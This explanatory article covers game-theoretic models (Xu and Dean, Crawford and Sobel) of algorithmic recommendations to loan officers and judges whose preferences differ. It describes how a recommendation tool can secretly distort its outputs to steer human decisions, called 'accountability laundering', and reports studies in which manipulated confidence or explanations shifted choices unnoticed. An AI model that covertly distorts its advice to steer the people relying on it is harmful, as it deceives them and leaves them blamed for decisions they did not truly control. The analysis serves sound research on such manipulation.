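# Strategic responses to algorithmic recommendations when the decision-maker's preferences differ

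## What is the situation, and what does the bias term measure?

Banks, courts and hospitals use algorithms that assess a case and recommend a decision, but a person makes the final choice. Much of the technical research on these decision aids concerns how accurate and fair the recommendations are. A smaller body of work draws on game theory (the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose) to study situations where the person may want a different outcome from the one the algorithm is designed to achieve. The algorithm can influence the decision only through its recommendation, and a person who understands the algorithm's goal can take that goal into account when interpreting the recommendation.

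Suppose a bank's algorithm uses a loan applicant's whole file, including credit history, income, past loans and dozens of other entries, to compute the probability that the applicant will repay. The loan officer sees a few of these entries and the algorithm's recommendation, then decides whether to lend and at what rate. The bank built the algorithm to serve its profits, but the officer thinks that some applicants, say women, should get somewhat better terms than profit alone would justify. She is not mistaken about anyone's chance of repaying, and she would want the same better terms for these applicants if she had read the whole file.

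In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) model cases like this one. They wanted to explain final decisions because good recommendations often fail to produce good decisions. For example, they cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues (2021) in which machine-learning recommendations did not improve clinicians' choice of antidepressants. With or without the recommendations, the clinicians did significantly worse than the machine-learning system alone.

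### The model

Each applicant has a long list of features, $x$. The algorithm observes the whole list, but the decision-maker uses only a part, $x' = A(x)$, where $A$ picks out the features she sees or cares about. The full list determines the state, $m = f(x)$, a number between 0 and 1 that sums up what matters for the decision. In the loan case, $m$ is the probability of repayment. The algorithm has $f$, so it computes $m$ exactly. The decision-maker has only a prior, which is her view of how likely each value of $m$ is before any recommendation arrives.

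The algorithm then sends a recommendation $n$, and the decision-maker makes a decision $y$. Xu and Dean put both on the same 0-to-1 scale as the state, with higher values more favourable to the applicant, so that a credit score, an interest rate and a repayment probability are comparable. The algorithm's recommendation rule specifies which $n$ it sends in each state. The recommendation $n$ need not equal $m$. Game theorists call this kind of message cheap talk because sending it does not itself reduce the algorithm's payoff, the decision-maker cannot check it, and it binds nobody.

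The algorithm is software and has no stake in the loan. Its "aim" is the objective that its owner, the bank, gave it, and its ideal decision, the one it "prefers", is whichever scores best under that objective.

The bias, $b = b(x')$, depends on the features that the decision-maker sees. The same officer may have a bias of 0.1 towards one group of applicants and none towards another. Since the algorithm also observes $x'$, both sides know $b$, and each knows that the other knows it. Each value of $x'$ therefore defines a separate game with its own $b$, and it is enough to analyse one. Xu and Dean take $b$ to be zero or positive, so the decision-maker wants a decision at least as high as the algorithm's ideal. For an officer who is harsher than the bank, the same analysis applies with the signs reversed.

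Write $U^A(y, m)$ for how well a decision serves the algorithm's objective and $U^J(y, m, b)$ for how well it serves the decision-maker (Xu and Dean call this person the "judge" in every setting, hence the J). Subscripts stand for derivatives: 1 for the decision, 2 for the state, 3 for the bias. The model then rests on these conditions:

- $U_{11} < 0$ for both, with a single maximum. Each side has exactly one ideal decision in each state, and a decision serves it worse the further it lies from that ideal.
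- $U_{12} > 0$ for both. When the state is higher, both want a higher decision.
- $U^J(y, m, 0) = U^A(y, m)$ and $U^J_{13} > 0$. With no bias the two sides agree, and a larger $b$ moves the decision-maker's ideal upwards.

The condition on $U_{12}$ means that both sides want the decision to move in the same direction when the facts change, which gives them a reason to communicate. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates this with monetary policy. Some advisers always want lower interest rates than others do, but all of them agree that a weak economy calls for lower rates than a strong one. An officer who wanted to lend most to the people least likely to repay would fall outside the model.

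Xu and Dean also assume that the decision-maker does not use $x'$ to guess at $m$, either because she does not know how features translate into repayment or because the few she sees tell her too little. This assumption probably matters less than it seems to, even though an officer who sees an applicant's income presumably infers something from it. Each $x'$ has its own game, so a decision-maker who drew inferences from it would enter each game with a different prior. The results depend much more on the assumption that she has no information the algorithm lacks. Xu and Dean suggest reading them as a "fundamental limit", the best case for the algorithm before noise or missing information weakens its position.

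For calculation, one simple version of the model is enough. Measure each side's loss by the squared distance between the decision and its ideal:

$$\text{algorithm: } (y - m)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{decision-maker: } (y - m - b)^2$$

The algorithm's ideal decision is $y = m$ and the decision-maker's is $y = m + b$. So $b$ is the distance between the two ideal decisions when both sides know the state, in the same units as the decision. Suppose $m = 0.60$ and $b = 0.10$. The ideal decision is then 0.60 under the bank's objective and 0.70 for the officer. If she knew the state, she would choose 0.70, with no loss to herself and a loss of $0.10^2 = 0.01$ under the algorithm's objective. A decision of 0.65 would give each side a loss of 0.0025.

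In their own worked example Xu and Dean use a curved version, where the decision-maker's ideal is

$$g_b(m) = \frac{e^b m}{e^b m + (1 - m)}.$$

Here $b$ shifts the odds rather than the decision itself. With $e^b = 2$ (so $b$ is about 0.69), the officer's ideal decision is 0.67 when the state is 0.50 and 0.95 when it is 0.90, and at 0 and 1 the two sides agree. This is arguably more realistic, since few loan officers want to lend to someone who is certain to default. Values of $b$ also can't be compared between the curved version and the simple one. With a constant bias, $m + b$ goes past the top of the scale when $m$ is close to 1. The usual remedy is to let the decision be any real number, as Sobel (2007) does in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes on the standard model.

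### Three reasons to depart from a recommendation

Suppose the algorithm gives an undistorted recommendation of 0.20 and the officer decides as if it were 0.33. An auditor of the bank's loans sees an override of 0.13 and wants to know why.

She may read 0.20 correctly and believe it, but still want this applicant to get terms 0.13 better than the bank's objective implies. The bias term measures this difference in preference, so here $b = 0.13$.

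She may instead misread the probability. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Xu and Dean represent this with a curve from psychology, the "linear in log odds" function,

$$w(p) = \frac{\delta p^{\gamma}}{\delta p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strongly the curve bends and $\delta$ how high it sits. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, a stated probability of 0.20 has the effect of 0.33. This officer wants exactly what the bank wants and misses it.

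She may instead have information that the algorithm lacks. For example, the applicant may have shown her a signed employment contract that is not in the file, and the true chance of repayment is 0.33. The recommendation is then wrong, and overriding it serves both sides.

| Reason for the override | Decision when $n = 0.20$ | Decision when $n = 0.80$ | What would remove the override |
|---|---|---|---|
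| Different preference ($b = 0.13$) | 0.33 | 0.93 | Different incentives or aims |
| Misread probability ($\gamma = 0.5$, $\delta = 1$) | 0.33 | 0.67 | A corrected or better-presented number |
| Information outside the file | 0.33 | Depends on the applicant | Adding the information to the file |

A single override isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but a series of them sometimes is. An officer with a constant bias raises every recommendation, while one who misreads probabilities raises low ones and lowers high ones. (The fall from 0.80 to 0.67 comes from Xu and Dean, whose example is a manager who lends too cautiously.) An officer with outside information treats applicants differently even when their visible features and recommendations are identical, and her overrides should predict who repays.

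In practice, the two kinds of officer are harder to tell apart. If $\delta$ is large enough, the misreading officer is also generous across most of the scale, much like a biased one. Xu and Dean discuss a pretrial judge who is more lenient to women than to men given the same recommendation, and they leave the reason open. The judge may favour women, or may know that women more often appear in court as scheduled, as an older study of pretrial release found. Xu and Dean also use the same parameter for both kinds of officer. In the first half of their paper, $\delta$ describes a mechanical reaction to the recommendation, and in the second half, $b = \log \delta$ represents what the decision-maker consciously wants.

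The two kinds of officer respond differently when the algorithm changes how it recommends. If it starts to understate its numbers, the officer who misreads probabilities keeps applying the same curve to whatever number she gets, while the officer with a different preference works out what the lower number now means and adjusts. In their slides, Xu and Dean contrast "different information" with "different objectives" and place their own work under objectives. The bias term measures only the difference in objectives. It doesn't measure errors or show who is right, since the officer's wish to lend more to some group might be prejudice or might be fairer than the bank's policy.

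### Best response, equilibrium and commitment

One numerical example can illustrate most of the game theory. Suppose every state between 0 and 1 is equally likely, $b = 0.10$, and the algorithm uses only two recommendations: "low" when $m$ is below 0.5 and "high" when it is above.

When the officer receives the recommendation "high", she uses Bayes' rule to revise her beliefs, weighting each state by its prior probability and by the probability that the recommendation rule produces "high" in that state. The recommendation is "high" only when the state is above 0.5, and always in that case, so she now regards every value from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely, with an average of 0.75.

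Her best response is the decision with the smallest expected loss given those beliefs. For squared losses, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$E[(y - m - b)^2 \mid n] = (y - b - E[m \mid n])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m \mid n).$$

She can bring the squared term to zero by choosing $y = E[m \mid n] + b$, the average state plus her bias. This is 0.85 after "high" and 0.35 after "low". Her remaining loss is the variance, which reflects how vague the recommendation was. Under the algorithm's objective, the expected loss is the same variance plus $b^2$, so vagueness adds equally to both sides' losses. Wolitzky (2024) concludes in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, that in the standard model, before anyone learns the state, the adviser and decision-maker both prefer the outcome in which more information gets through.

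The algorithm's best response is the recommendation that leads to the decision nearest to $m$. For an applicant with $m = 0.55$, the rule prescribes "high", which leads to a decision of 0.85, 0.30 away from $m$. "Low" would lead to 0.35, only 0.20 away. An algorithm that chose case by case would therefore send "low", and an officer who realised this would stop taking "high" to mean above 0.5 and "low" to mean below it.

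In an equilibrium, the recommendation rule and the decision rule are best responses to each other, and the decision-maker's beliefs follow from the recommendation rule by Bayes' rule. The low/high rule split at 0.5 is not part of an equilibrium, and neither is complete honesty. If the officer took every recommendation at face value and decided $n + 0.10$, the algorithm would do better by recommending $m - 0.10$. An uninformative equilibrium always exists, in which the algorithm sends the same recommendation whatever the state, and the officer ignores it and decides $0.5 + 0.10 = 0.60$ for everybody. When the two sides disagree, any other equilibrium reveals only a range in which the state lies.

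Commitment changes what the algorithm can do. If the bank fixed the low/high rule in advance, and the officer could rely on the bank to keep to it, the algorithm would have to send "high" at 0.55 even though "low" would serve its objective better. The officer could then go on trusting the word. Wolitzky sorts the main models of communication by who can commit to a rule. In cheap talk, neither side can. In "Bayesian persuasion", the adviser can commit to a rule for what to disclose, and in "delegation", the decision-maker can commit to a rule for how to react. Software is hard to place among these models. Its code is a rule written down in advance, which resembles commitment, but the owner can retrain it and the officer usually cannot inspect it.

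Control is the extent to which final decisions match the algorithm's ideal. Xu and Dean say that the algorithm has full control in a case if some available recommendation leads to exactly the ideal decision. Control can also be partial, and the algorithm's expected loss over all cases measures how far it falls short of full control.

### Where the model comes from

According to Wolitzky, Thomas Schelling noted in 1960 that talk has a different effect between parties with common interests than between parties with opposed ones. Crawford and Sobel (1982) developed the model that most later work uses, in *Strategic Information Transmission*, to study the cases in between. In their model, a better-informed Sender sends a signal to a Receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel showed that communication is more informative, in a precise sense, when the two parties'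 preferences are more similar. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Jerry Green and Nancy Stokey, whose paper circulated in 1981, with pioneering the same approach. It also distinguishes this approach from models of verifiable disclosure, where the adviser may withhold information but cannot lie. A bank that simply handed its officer the relevant pages of the file would be closer to disclosure than to cheap talk.

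The 1982 theorem is correct, but its original proof contains some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021) gave a counterexample to those statements and a correct proof of the theorem. Xu and Dean prove their own version by citing the original proof, so the corrected proof is the one to read alongside their version.

Cowgill and Stevenson (2020), in *Algorithmic Social Engineering*, applied these models to the practice of adjusting an algorithm's predictions to push decision-makers towards a social outcome, such as fewer people in jail. They argue that manipulating predictions to express a policy preference removes information from them, and that decision-makers may respond by ignoring them. Imagine a court tool that lowers the risk scores of one group of defendants. A judge who knows the exact reduction can add it back, so the reduction has no effect. If she knows only that the scores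 were lowered, they are noisier to her than before and she will rely on them less. If the tool rates everyone in the group "low", she learns nothing about any of them and relies on what she already believed. Cowgill and Stevenson conclude that such systems should be designed to keep predictions and preferences separate, and that manipulation has clear limits when the problem is what decision-makers want rather than what they know.

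Cowgill and Stevenson set out exceptions to the argument in *Online Appendix to Algorithmic Social Engineering*. Some adjustments make a prediction more accurate, which helps any judge, whatever she prefers. For example, if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, a score trained on arrests overstates that group's risk, and an adjustment can correct this. The argument also fails if the algorithm's advice changes the judge's preferences. They knew of no research that measured this, and thought it unlikely for career judges with settled views. Finally, the argument fails if the judge never notices the manipulation. They reply that she can notice it without statistics, because advocates of new algorithms announce their purposes in public. That seems right for a prominent bail reform, but less convincing for a private bank that quietly retrains its scoring model, because the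 loan officer may have no announcement to read. Penalties for ignoring a recommendation are a separate matter, since they change the decision-maker's incentives without changing her information.

Xu and Dean's contribution was to compare the 1982 game with a model of a person who reacts mechanically, which shows what the algorithm loses when the person begins to think strategically. Later papers have changed the players. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (2025), the algorithm narrows down a set of options for people who know their own preferences only imperfectly. These people can gain more from a misaligned algorithm than from an aligned one because it makes different mistakes. Xu and Dean's decision-maker cannot benefit in this way, since she knows exactly what she wants in every state. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) keeps the 1982 game but makes the adviser a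 program that learns by trial and error which messages serve it best.

In the standard version of the 1982 model, as Sobel's notes give it, the Receiver's ideal equals the state and the informed Sender wants $b$ more. In 2023, Xu and Dean instead gave the algorithm the ideal that equals the state and gave the human the bias. This makes no difference to the strategic problem, because only the gap between the two ideals matters. Subtracting the officer's bias from her decision gives $z = y - b$. Her loss becomes $(z - m)^2$, so she wants $z$ to match the state. The algorithm's loss becomes $(z - (m - b))^2$, so it is now the adviser, and it wants $b$ less. Replacing $m$ with $1 - m$ and $z$ with $1 - z$ reverses the scale, and the adviser then wants $b$ more, as in the 1982 model. This reversal leaves the prior unchanged when all states are equally likely. Results from the older literature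 therefore carry over to the loan officer, except that whatever the 1982 model places at the top of the scale appears here at the bottom, among the applicants least likely to repay.

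## How far can an algorithm steer someone who does not react to being steered?

The loan officer described so far interprets each recommendation in light of the algorithm's objective. Xu and Dean start with a simpler person, who applies the same rule to every recommendation whatever the algorithm does. The rule is a function, $y = g(n, x')$, so the decision $y$ depends only on the recommendation $n$ and the visible features $x'$. The algorithm has access to this function, and its objective is to make the final decision equal $m = f(x)$.

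The algorithm's best recommendation here does not depend on why the person's decisions depart from its ideal. A preference for one group of applicants, a habit of misreading probabilities and a rule of thumb from an old training manual can all produce the same $g$, and therefore the same best recommendation.

### When does the algorithm have full control?

In symbols, the algorithm has full control in a case with features $x$ if $g(n, x') = f(x)$ for some $n$ between 0 and 1. This holds exactly when $f(x)$ lies in the range of $g$ for those visible features, meaning the set of decisions that some recommendation can produce. The proof takes two lines:

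- If $f(x)$ is in the range, then by the definition of a range some $n$ gives $g(n, x') = f(x)$, and the algorithm recommends that $n$.
- If $f(x)$ is not in the range, no $n$ gives $g(n, x') = f(x)$, so the algorithm lacks full control.

A large distortion therefore does not by itself prevent control. An officer who treated every recommendation $n$ as $1 - n$ would be fully controllable, because the algorithm could recommend 0.2 to get the officer to act on 0.8. Control fails only when no recommendation would lead the person to make the ideal decision.

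Xu and Dean give an example of this failure with a judge who looks only at which group a defendant belongs to. For one group, the ideal decision in some case is 0.8, but no recommendation leads the judge to a decision that high. Suppose his decisions for this group never exceed 0.6. The algorithm's best option is then a recommendation that leads to 0.6, and its loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. A narrow range does no harm if the ideal decisions fall inside it. A judge who considers only harsh sentences for murder is still fully controllable in murder cases if the algorithm's ideal is always a harsh sentence.

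Ordinary habits can limit the range of decisions an algorithm can produce. Suppose an officer forms her own estimate and then moves halfway towards the recommendation. If her estimate is 0.5 and the recommendation is a probability, her decision can only fall between 0.25 and 0.75. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model a person who averages in this way, but they let the adviser recommend any number, so their adviser could get this officer to 0.8 by recommending 1.1.

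### The log-odds rule

Xu and Dean's main example of a fixed rule is the linear-in-log-odds curve already introduced for misread probabilities, with an elevation $\delta$ that now depends on the visible features. The rule attaches a weight to each visible feature ($\beta$ stands for the list of weights), and a higher weighted sum gives a higher elevation. The rule is easiest to follow in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. In these terms,

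$$\frac{y}{1-y} = \delta \left(\frac{n}{1-n}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

The decision-maker raises the recommended odds to the power $\gamma$ and multiplies the result by $\delta$. Taking logarithms gives a straight line with slope $\gamma$, hence the name.

The curvature, $\gamma$, measures how well the person distinguishes between intermediate probabilities. At $\gamma = 1$, odds of 4 stay at 4, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ they shrink to 2. When $\gamma$ is close to 0, nearly every recommendation leads to the same decision. Xu and Dean compare this to a young child who recognises "certainly will" and "certainly will not" but treats everything in between as "maybe". People betting in a field they know well have a curvature closer to 1.

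Of two people with the same recommendation, the one with the higher elevation, $\delta$, always gets the more favourable decision.

When $\gamma$ is below 1, the decision-maker leaves exactly one recommendation between 0 and 1 unchanged. She raises recommendations below this fixed point and lowers those above it. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, which uses the same curve to study how sure people are of their own judgements, replaces the elevation with the fixed point $p_0$. The two versions are equivalent when $\gamma$ is below 1, with $\log \delta = (1-\gamma)\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$.

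Under the log-odds rule, the algorithm has full control as long as $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are above zero. A recommendation of 0 leads to a decision of 0, a recommendation of 1 leads to a decision of 1, and the curve rises without gaps in between. It therefore passes through every possible ideal decision exactly once. Solving for the recommendation gives

$$\frac{n}{1-n} = \left(\frac{1}{\delta}\cdot\frac{m}{1-m}\right)^{1/\gamma}.$$

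The cautious loan manager who reads 0.80 as 0.67 has $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$, so he takes the square root of the odds, which turns 4 into 2. To make him decide 0.80 for an applicant whose chance of repaying is 0.80, the algorithm must recommend odds of 16, a probability of 0.94, because the square root of 16 is 4.

The other example is the pretrial judge who is more lenient to women. If a woman and a man should both get a decision of 0.4, Xu and Dean calculate that the algorithm must recommend 0.27 for her and 0.64 for him. They draw the judge's two curves without stating the parameters, but a curvature of 0.5 with elevations of about 1.1 for women and 0.5 for men reproduces both numbers.

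| Case | $\gamma$ | $\delta$ | Ideal decision | Decision after an honest recommendation | Recommendation that produces the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Female defendant | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Male defendant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

An auditor who compared only the recommendations would see a tool that rates a woman far below a man with an identical case, even though the decisions treat the two defendants alike. A fairness test of the tool alone can therefore wrongly suggest that the whole system is fair or that it is unfair.

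When the curvature is low, full control also requires very fine-grained recommendations. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$, inducing a decision of 0.8 takes a recommendation with odds of more than a million to one. If the officer's screen shows only whole percentages up to 99%, the highest decision the algorithm can induce is 0.61. The officer's own perception may impose a similar limit. *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty* describes a psychological model in which people represent probabilities as log-odds on a bounded scale. If all recommendations beyond some point feel the same to the officer, the algorithm cannot induce the most extreme decisions.

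### Learning the rule from past decisions

So far the algorithm has been given the rule. Xu and Dean show that it can often learn the rule from records of past cases, which contain the full file, the visible features, the recommendation and the decision. They assume that the algorithm is given the general form of the rule, such as the log-odds form, and has to find only $\gamma$ and $\beta$.

The most useful records are pairs of cases that looked the same to the decision-maker but carried different recommendations. Suppose the algorithm recommended 0.80 for one applicant and 0.20 for another who looked the same to the loan manager, and he decided 0.67 and 0.33. He saw the same features both times, so $\delta$ was the same, and only the recommendations can explain the difference. The recommended odds were 4 and 1/4, a ratio of 16. The odds in his decisions were 2 and 1/2, a ratio of 4. The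 curvature is the power that turns 16 into 4, which is 0.5. Putting this into the rule for the first applicant gives $2 = \delta \cdot 4^{0.5}$, so $\delta = 1$.

Honest recommendations can produce such pairs. The algorithm uses the whole file, so it can honestly give different recommendations for two applicants who look identical to the manager but have different chances of repaying. If the manager sees only an applicant's gender, for example, the records just need to include people of the same gender with different credit scores. Adding random variation to the recommendations would also work, but it would make some of the advice worse. A clean audit of past recommendations therefore offers little reassurance about future ones, since a period of completely honest recommendations can supply all the data needed for steering.

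More generally, Xu and Dean prove that the records determine the parameters if they meet two conditions:

- **Rank condition.** The records must contain enough different combinations of visible features to separate the effect of each. If every woman in them was a first-time borrower and every man a repeat borrower, nobody could tell whether the manager was reacting to gender or to experience. The curvature must also affect at least one decision. A recommendation of 0.5 means odds of 1, which stay at 1 whatever the power, so records with no other recommendation reveal nothing about $\gamma$.
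- **Independence condition.** The effect of the curvature must vary between cases in a way that a weighted sum of the visible features can't reproduce. If recommendations always moved in step with income, a strong reaction to the recommendation and a strong reaction to income could lead to the same decisions. A pair of lookalike cases with different recommendations rules this out under the log-odds rule.

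Two cases are enough to find the curvature only because the model has no noise and the assumed form is correct. Almost any two decisions that rise with the recommendation will fit some log-odds curve, even if the manager uses a different rule. In practice, the algorithm would need many cases, including some for testing the fitted curve.

Yes-or-no decisions make steering easier, but they make the rule harder to learn because each past decision shows only whether a case met the manager's threshold. Suppose he approves a loan whenever the chance of repayment feels like at least 0.70. If an applicant's chance is 0.80, it feels like 0.67 to him, so he refuses. Any recommendation of 0.85 or more would change his mind, so the algorithm no longer has to recommend exactly 0.94.

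### What if people are less predictable?

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried something close to the loan manager's correction on real people. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as which of two periods a painting came from. They then saw "AI" advice, which was actually the average answer of an earlier group, and could revise their answers. The researchers trained a model on thousands of these responses to predict whether people would revise and by how much. They used the model to find which distortion of the advice's stated confidence would most improve the final answers, and it was exaggeration. In a test on new participants in the UK, final answers were 5.2 percentage points more accurate with exaggerated confidence than with unaltered confidence. The gain was 8.5 points for paintings and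 1.7 for recognising cities.

This supports the idea that an owner can learn how people respond and use that knowledge to change their decisions. The influence falls well short of full control, since people in the data behind the model left their answers essentially unchanged about half the time. The tasks also favoured exaggeration because the advice was more accurate than the people receiving it. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts such as clinicians.

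Unpredictability of this kind sets a limit that better recommendations can't remove. Liu and Sinchaisri calculate it for a person who may or may not consult a personal AI assistant after hearing from the adviser. If the adviser knows that she always consults it, and can predict its answer, it can offset the assistant's influence exactly. The same is true if she never does. If she consults it with probability $p$, one recommendation has to serve both situations, and the smallest achievable loss is

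$$\frac{t^2 d^2}{\dfrac{(1+t)^2}{p} + \dfrac{1}{1-p}},$$

where $d$ is the gap between the decision the adviser wants and the assistant's recommendation, and $t$ is the assistant's weight relative to everything else she considers. With $p = 0.5$, $t = 1$ and $d = 0.2$, the loss is 0.004, equivalent to missing the target by about 0.06 every time.

Liu and Sinchaisri also tested a cruder form of offsetting on 69 people, who made forecasts for a fictional city on a scale from 0 to 1,000. In the offsetting rounds, the adviser's and the assistant's numbers were equally far from the true answer on opposite sides, so their average was exactly right. The average error was 24.9 with offsetting and 30.3 without. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 15.4 lower to 4.5 higher with offsetting, so it may have had no effect. Much of the remaining error probably came from people's own first guesses,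 which had about a third of the weight when measured in earlier rounds.

Noise can do more damage when decisions build on each other. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) shows that even rare departures from the recommendations can make the results arbitrarily poor, and possibly worse than current practice. For example, the second step of a treatment plan may be safe only if the doctor carried out the first. Such a plan could be the best one for a doctor who always complies but a terrible one for a doctor who complies nine times in ten. The paper therefore proposes adjusting recommendations to the expected level of compliance.

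The assumption that the officer has no private information is harder to defend. Suppose that applicants with high scores also tend to interview well, and that the officer reacts to the interview, which is not in the file. The records will then make her look more responsive to the recommendation than she is. An algorithm that treats all her overrides as distortions will also steer against the useful ones. Xu and Dean suggest either asking her what she knows and including it in the calculation, or trying to separate her bias from her information and correcting only the bias. They say the separation is difficult in general because it requires assumptions about what she might know and want. Asking her is simpler, but an officer who disagrees with the bank may not answer honestly.

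The rule may also change over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, distinguish an algorithm's effect on someone using it for the first time from its effect on someone who has used it for every earlier case. People may come to rely on it too much, grow tired of its alerts, or learn when to trust it. Only 51 of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed accounted for such changes. One field experiment they mention, on a judge making pretrial decisions, found no effect of earlier cases on later ones, though its test may have been too weak to detect one. According to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), workload and trust also affect a judge's response, so a rule learned in one court may not hold in a busier one.

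Small changes in how the loan manager responds to recommendations matter because steering relies on his old response. Suppose practice raises his curvature from 0.5 to 0.7. An honest recommendation of 0.80 then leads to a decision of 0.73, and the steering recommendation of 0.94 leads to 0.87, so both miss 0.80 by 0.07. If he learns to read probabilities correctly, the honest recommendation leads to exactly 0.80 and the steering one to 0.94. Steering may itself change his response. He will see about one in five applicants with a 0.94 recommendation default, when that number implies one in seventeen, and he may start to discount such recommendations without suspecting manipulation.

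### Who answers for a steered decision?

Xu and Dean worry about an owner who presents a tool as a decision aid and secretly designs it to control decisions. The owner gets the outcomes it wants, while the human appears to have the final say and takes the blame. They call this "accountability laundering". If the male defendant in their example fails to appear in court, the judge has to defend a decision of 0.40, although an honest recommendation would have led the judge to choose 0.29.

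In practice, a recommendation may also shift some blame away from the decision-maker. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases where judges received algorithmic recommendations with cases where they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and she considers this consistent with recommendations changing what judges stand to lose from certain decisions. A judge may expect less criticism for a release that the algorithm recommended. If so, the algorithm's owner influences decisions partly by protecting judges from blame, which the fixed-rule model leaves out.

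There is also a case for steering. An honest recommendation of 0.8 leads the loan manager to treat a good applicant as a mediocre one, which harms the applicant. Xu and Dean also describe a manager who is unjustifiably lenient to applicants of his own racial group. Lower recommendations for that group could offset his favouritism. An applicant from another group may not see an honest recommendation that leaves the favouritism in place as the more ethical choice.

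The same technique can steer people toward better or worse decisions. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) left an AI's predictions unchanged and altered the accompanying explanations, using a learned model of how people respond. Decisions became significantly less fair when the explanations were designed to bias people against certain groups, and improved in most tasks when they were designed to help. People generally noticed nothing odd about the explanations, and checking the predictions would not have revealed the manipulation because only the explanations had changed.

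Some of these cases differ in whether the decision-maker would accept the steering if he knew about it. The loan manager who misreads probabilities wants to treat a 0.8 applicant as a 0.8 applicant, and the false number helps him do so. If the bank told him that it stretches the scale to suit the way people read probabilities, he would have little reason to object, though he might need time to get used to the new scale. Even so, Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their exaggerated advice can mislead users, and they don't propose the method for practical use. The manager who favours his own group would object, though his objection may deserve no weight if the law forbids what he is doing. But he could reverse the adjustment if the bank told him about it, so steering him depends on keeping it secret.

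## What happens once the decision-maker best-responds?

The manager who favours his own group could discover the bank's adjustment without being told, because applicants the tool underrates will repay more often than their scores imply. Xu and Dean assume that the decision-maker knows the recommendation rule and work out how she responds to it. They leave open how people detect manipulation.

### Taking turns

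Xu and Dean begin with a game where the two sides take turns adopting the rule that works best against the other's latest rule, without considering how the other will react. They use the curved version of the model, where an officer with $e^b = 2$ wants the true odds doubled. For an applicant with $m = 0.5$, the true odds are 1, and the algorithm's ideal decision is 1/2. The officer wants odds of 2, which means a decision of 2/3.

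On the first turn, the algorithm must recommend its true estimate, a probability of 1/2. The officer doubles the odds and decides 2/3. On the second turn, the algorithm corrects for her doubling as if it were a fixed rule. It recommends odds of 1/2, a probability of 1/3, which she doubles to reach a decision of 1/2. By the third turn, she knows that a recommendation of 1/3 stands for 1/2, so she multiplies the recommended odds by 4, doubling once to undo the algorithm's correction and again to reach the 2/3 she wants.

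| Turn | Who revises | Recommendation | Officer multiplies the odds by | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officer | 1/2 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 2 | Algorithm | 1/3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | Officer | 1/3 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | Algorithm | 1/5 | 4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | Officer | 1/5 | 8 | 2/3 |
| 6 | Algorithm | 1/9 | 8 | 1/2 |

The algorithm has full control on every even turn. It loses control on the next turn because its correction gives each state its own recommendation, so an officer who knows the rule can infer the state from the recommendation. Whichever side revised last gets its ideal decision. In practice, control would then depend on how quickly each side reacts. If the officer needs a year of repayment records to notice a change and the bank needs a month to retrain the algorithm, the bank gets its ideal decision in twelve months out of thirteen.

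The recommendations also cluster near zero. After ten corrections, the algorithm recommends the true odds divided by 1,024. An applicant with a 0.9 chance of repaying gets a recommendation below 0.01, and one with a 0.5 chance gets about 0.001. If the officer sees exact numbers, she can recover the true odds by multiplying the recommended odds by 1,024. If her screen shows whole percentages, every applicant whose chance of repaying is below about 0.84 appears as 0%.

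Xu and Dean follow the process to its limit, where the algorithm recommends 0 in every state except 1, and the officer decides 0 after a recommendation of 0 and 1 after anything else. They describe this as a loss of both information and control. However, the limit is not an equilibrium. If nearly every applicant gets a recommendation of 0 and all states are equally likely, the officer's best response to 0 is her average ideal decision, about 0.61. The turn-by-turn game explains why steering doesn't last, but to find where the two sides end up, we need a pair of rules that neither would want to revise.

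### Why the algorithm can't reveal every state

In the simple version of the model, with $b = 0.12$, if the recommendation rule gives every state its own recommendation, the officer infers the state $m$ from it and decides $m + 0.12$. For an applicant with $m = 0.60$, she decides 0.72. But if the algorithm sends the recommendation for 0.48 instead, she decides 0.60, which is the algorithm's ideal decision for this applicant.

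The same deviation works in every state from 0.12 upwards. Between 0 and 0.12, the algorithm can't get its exact ideal, but it gets closer by sending the recommendation assigned to state 0. The rule is therefore not a best response to the officer's decoding and cannot be part of an equilibrium. This rules out complete honesty, as well as any understated or scrambled code that the officer can decode.

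The algorithm also cannot come close to full revelation by using thousands of very narrow ranges. Suppose that in some equilibrium the officer chooses $u$ after one recommendation and a higher value, $v$, after another. Let $c$ be their midpoint.

- The algorithm sends the recommendation that leads to $v$ only when the state is at least $c$, because $u$ is closer to its ideal in any lower state.
- The officer knows this, so after that recommendation she expects a state of at least $c$ and decides at least $c + b$.
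- So $v$ is at least $b$ above the halfway point, and $u$ and $v$ are at least $2b$ apart.

With $b = 0.12$, any two equilibrium decisions must be at least 0.24 apart, so there are only a few of them. Xu and Dean adapt a more general version of this result from Crawford and Sobel. If the two ideals differ at every state in a range, the decisions those states lead to are separated by some minimum gap, and there are finitely many of them.

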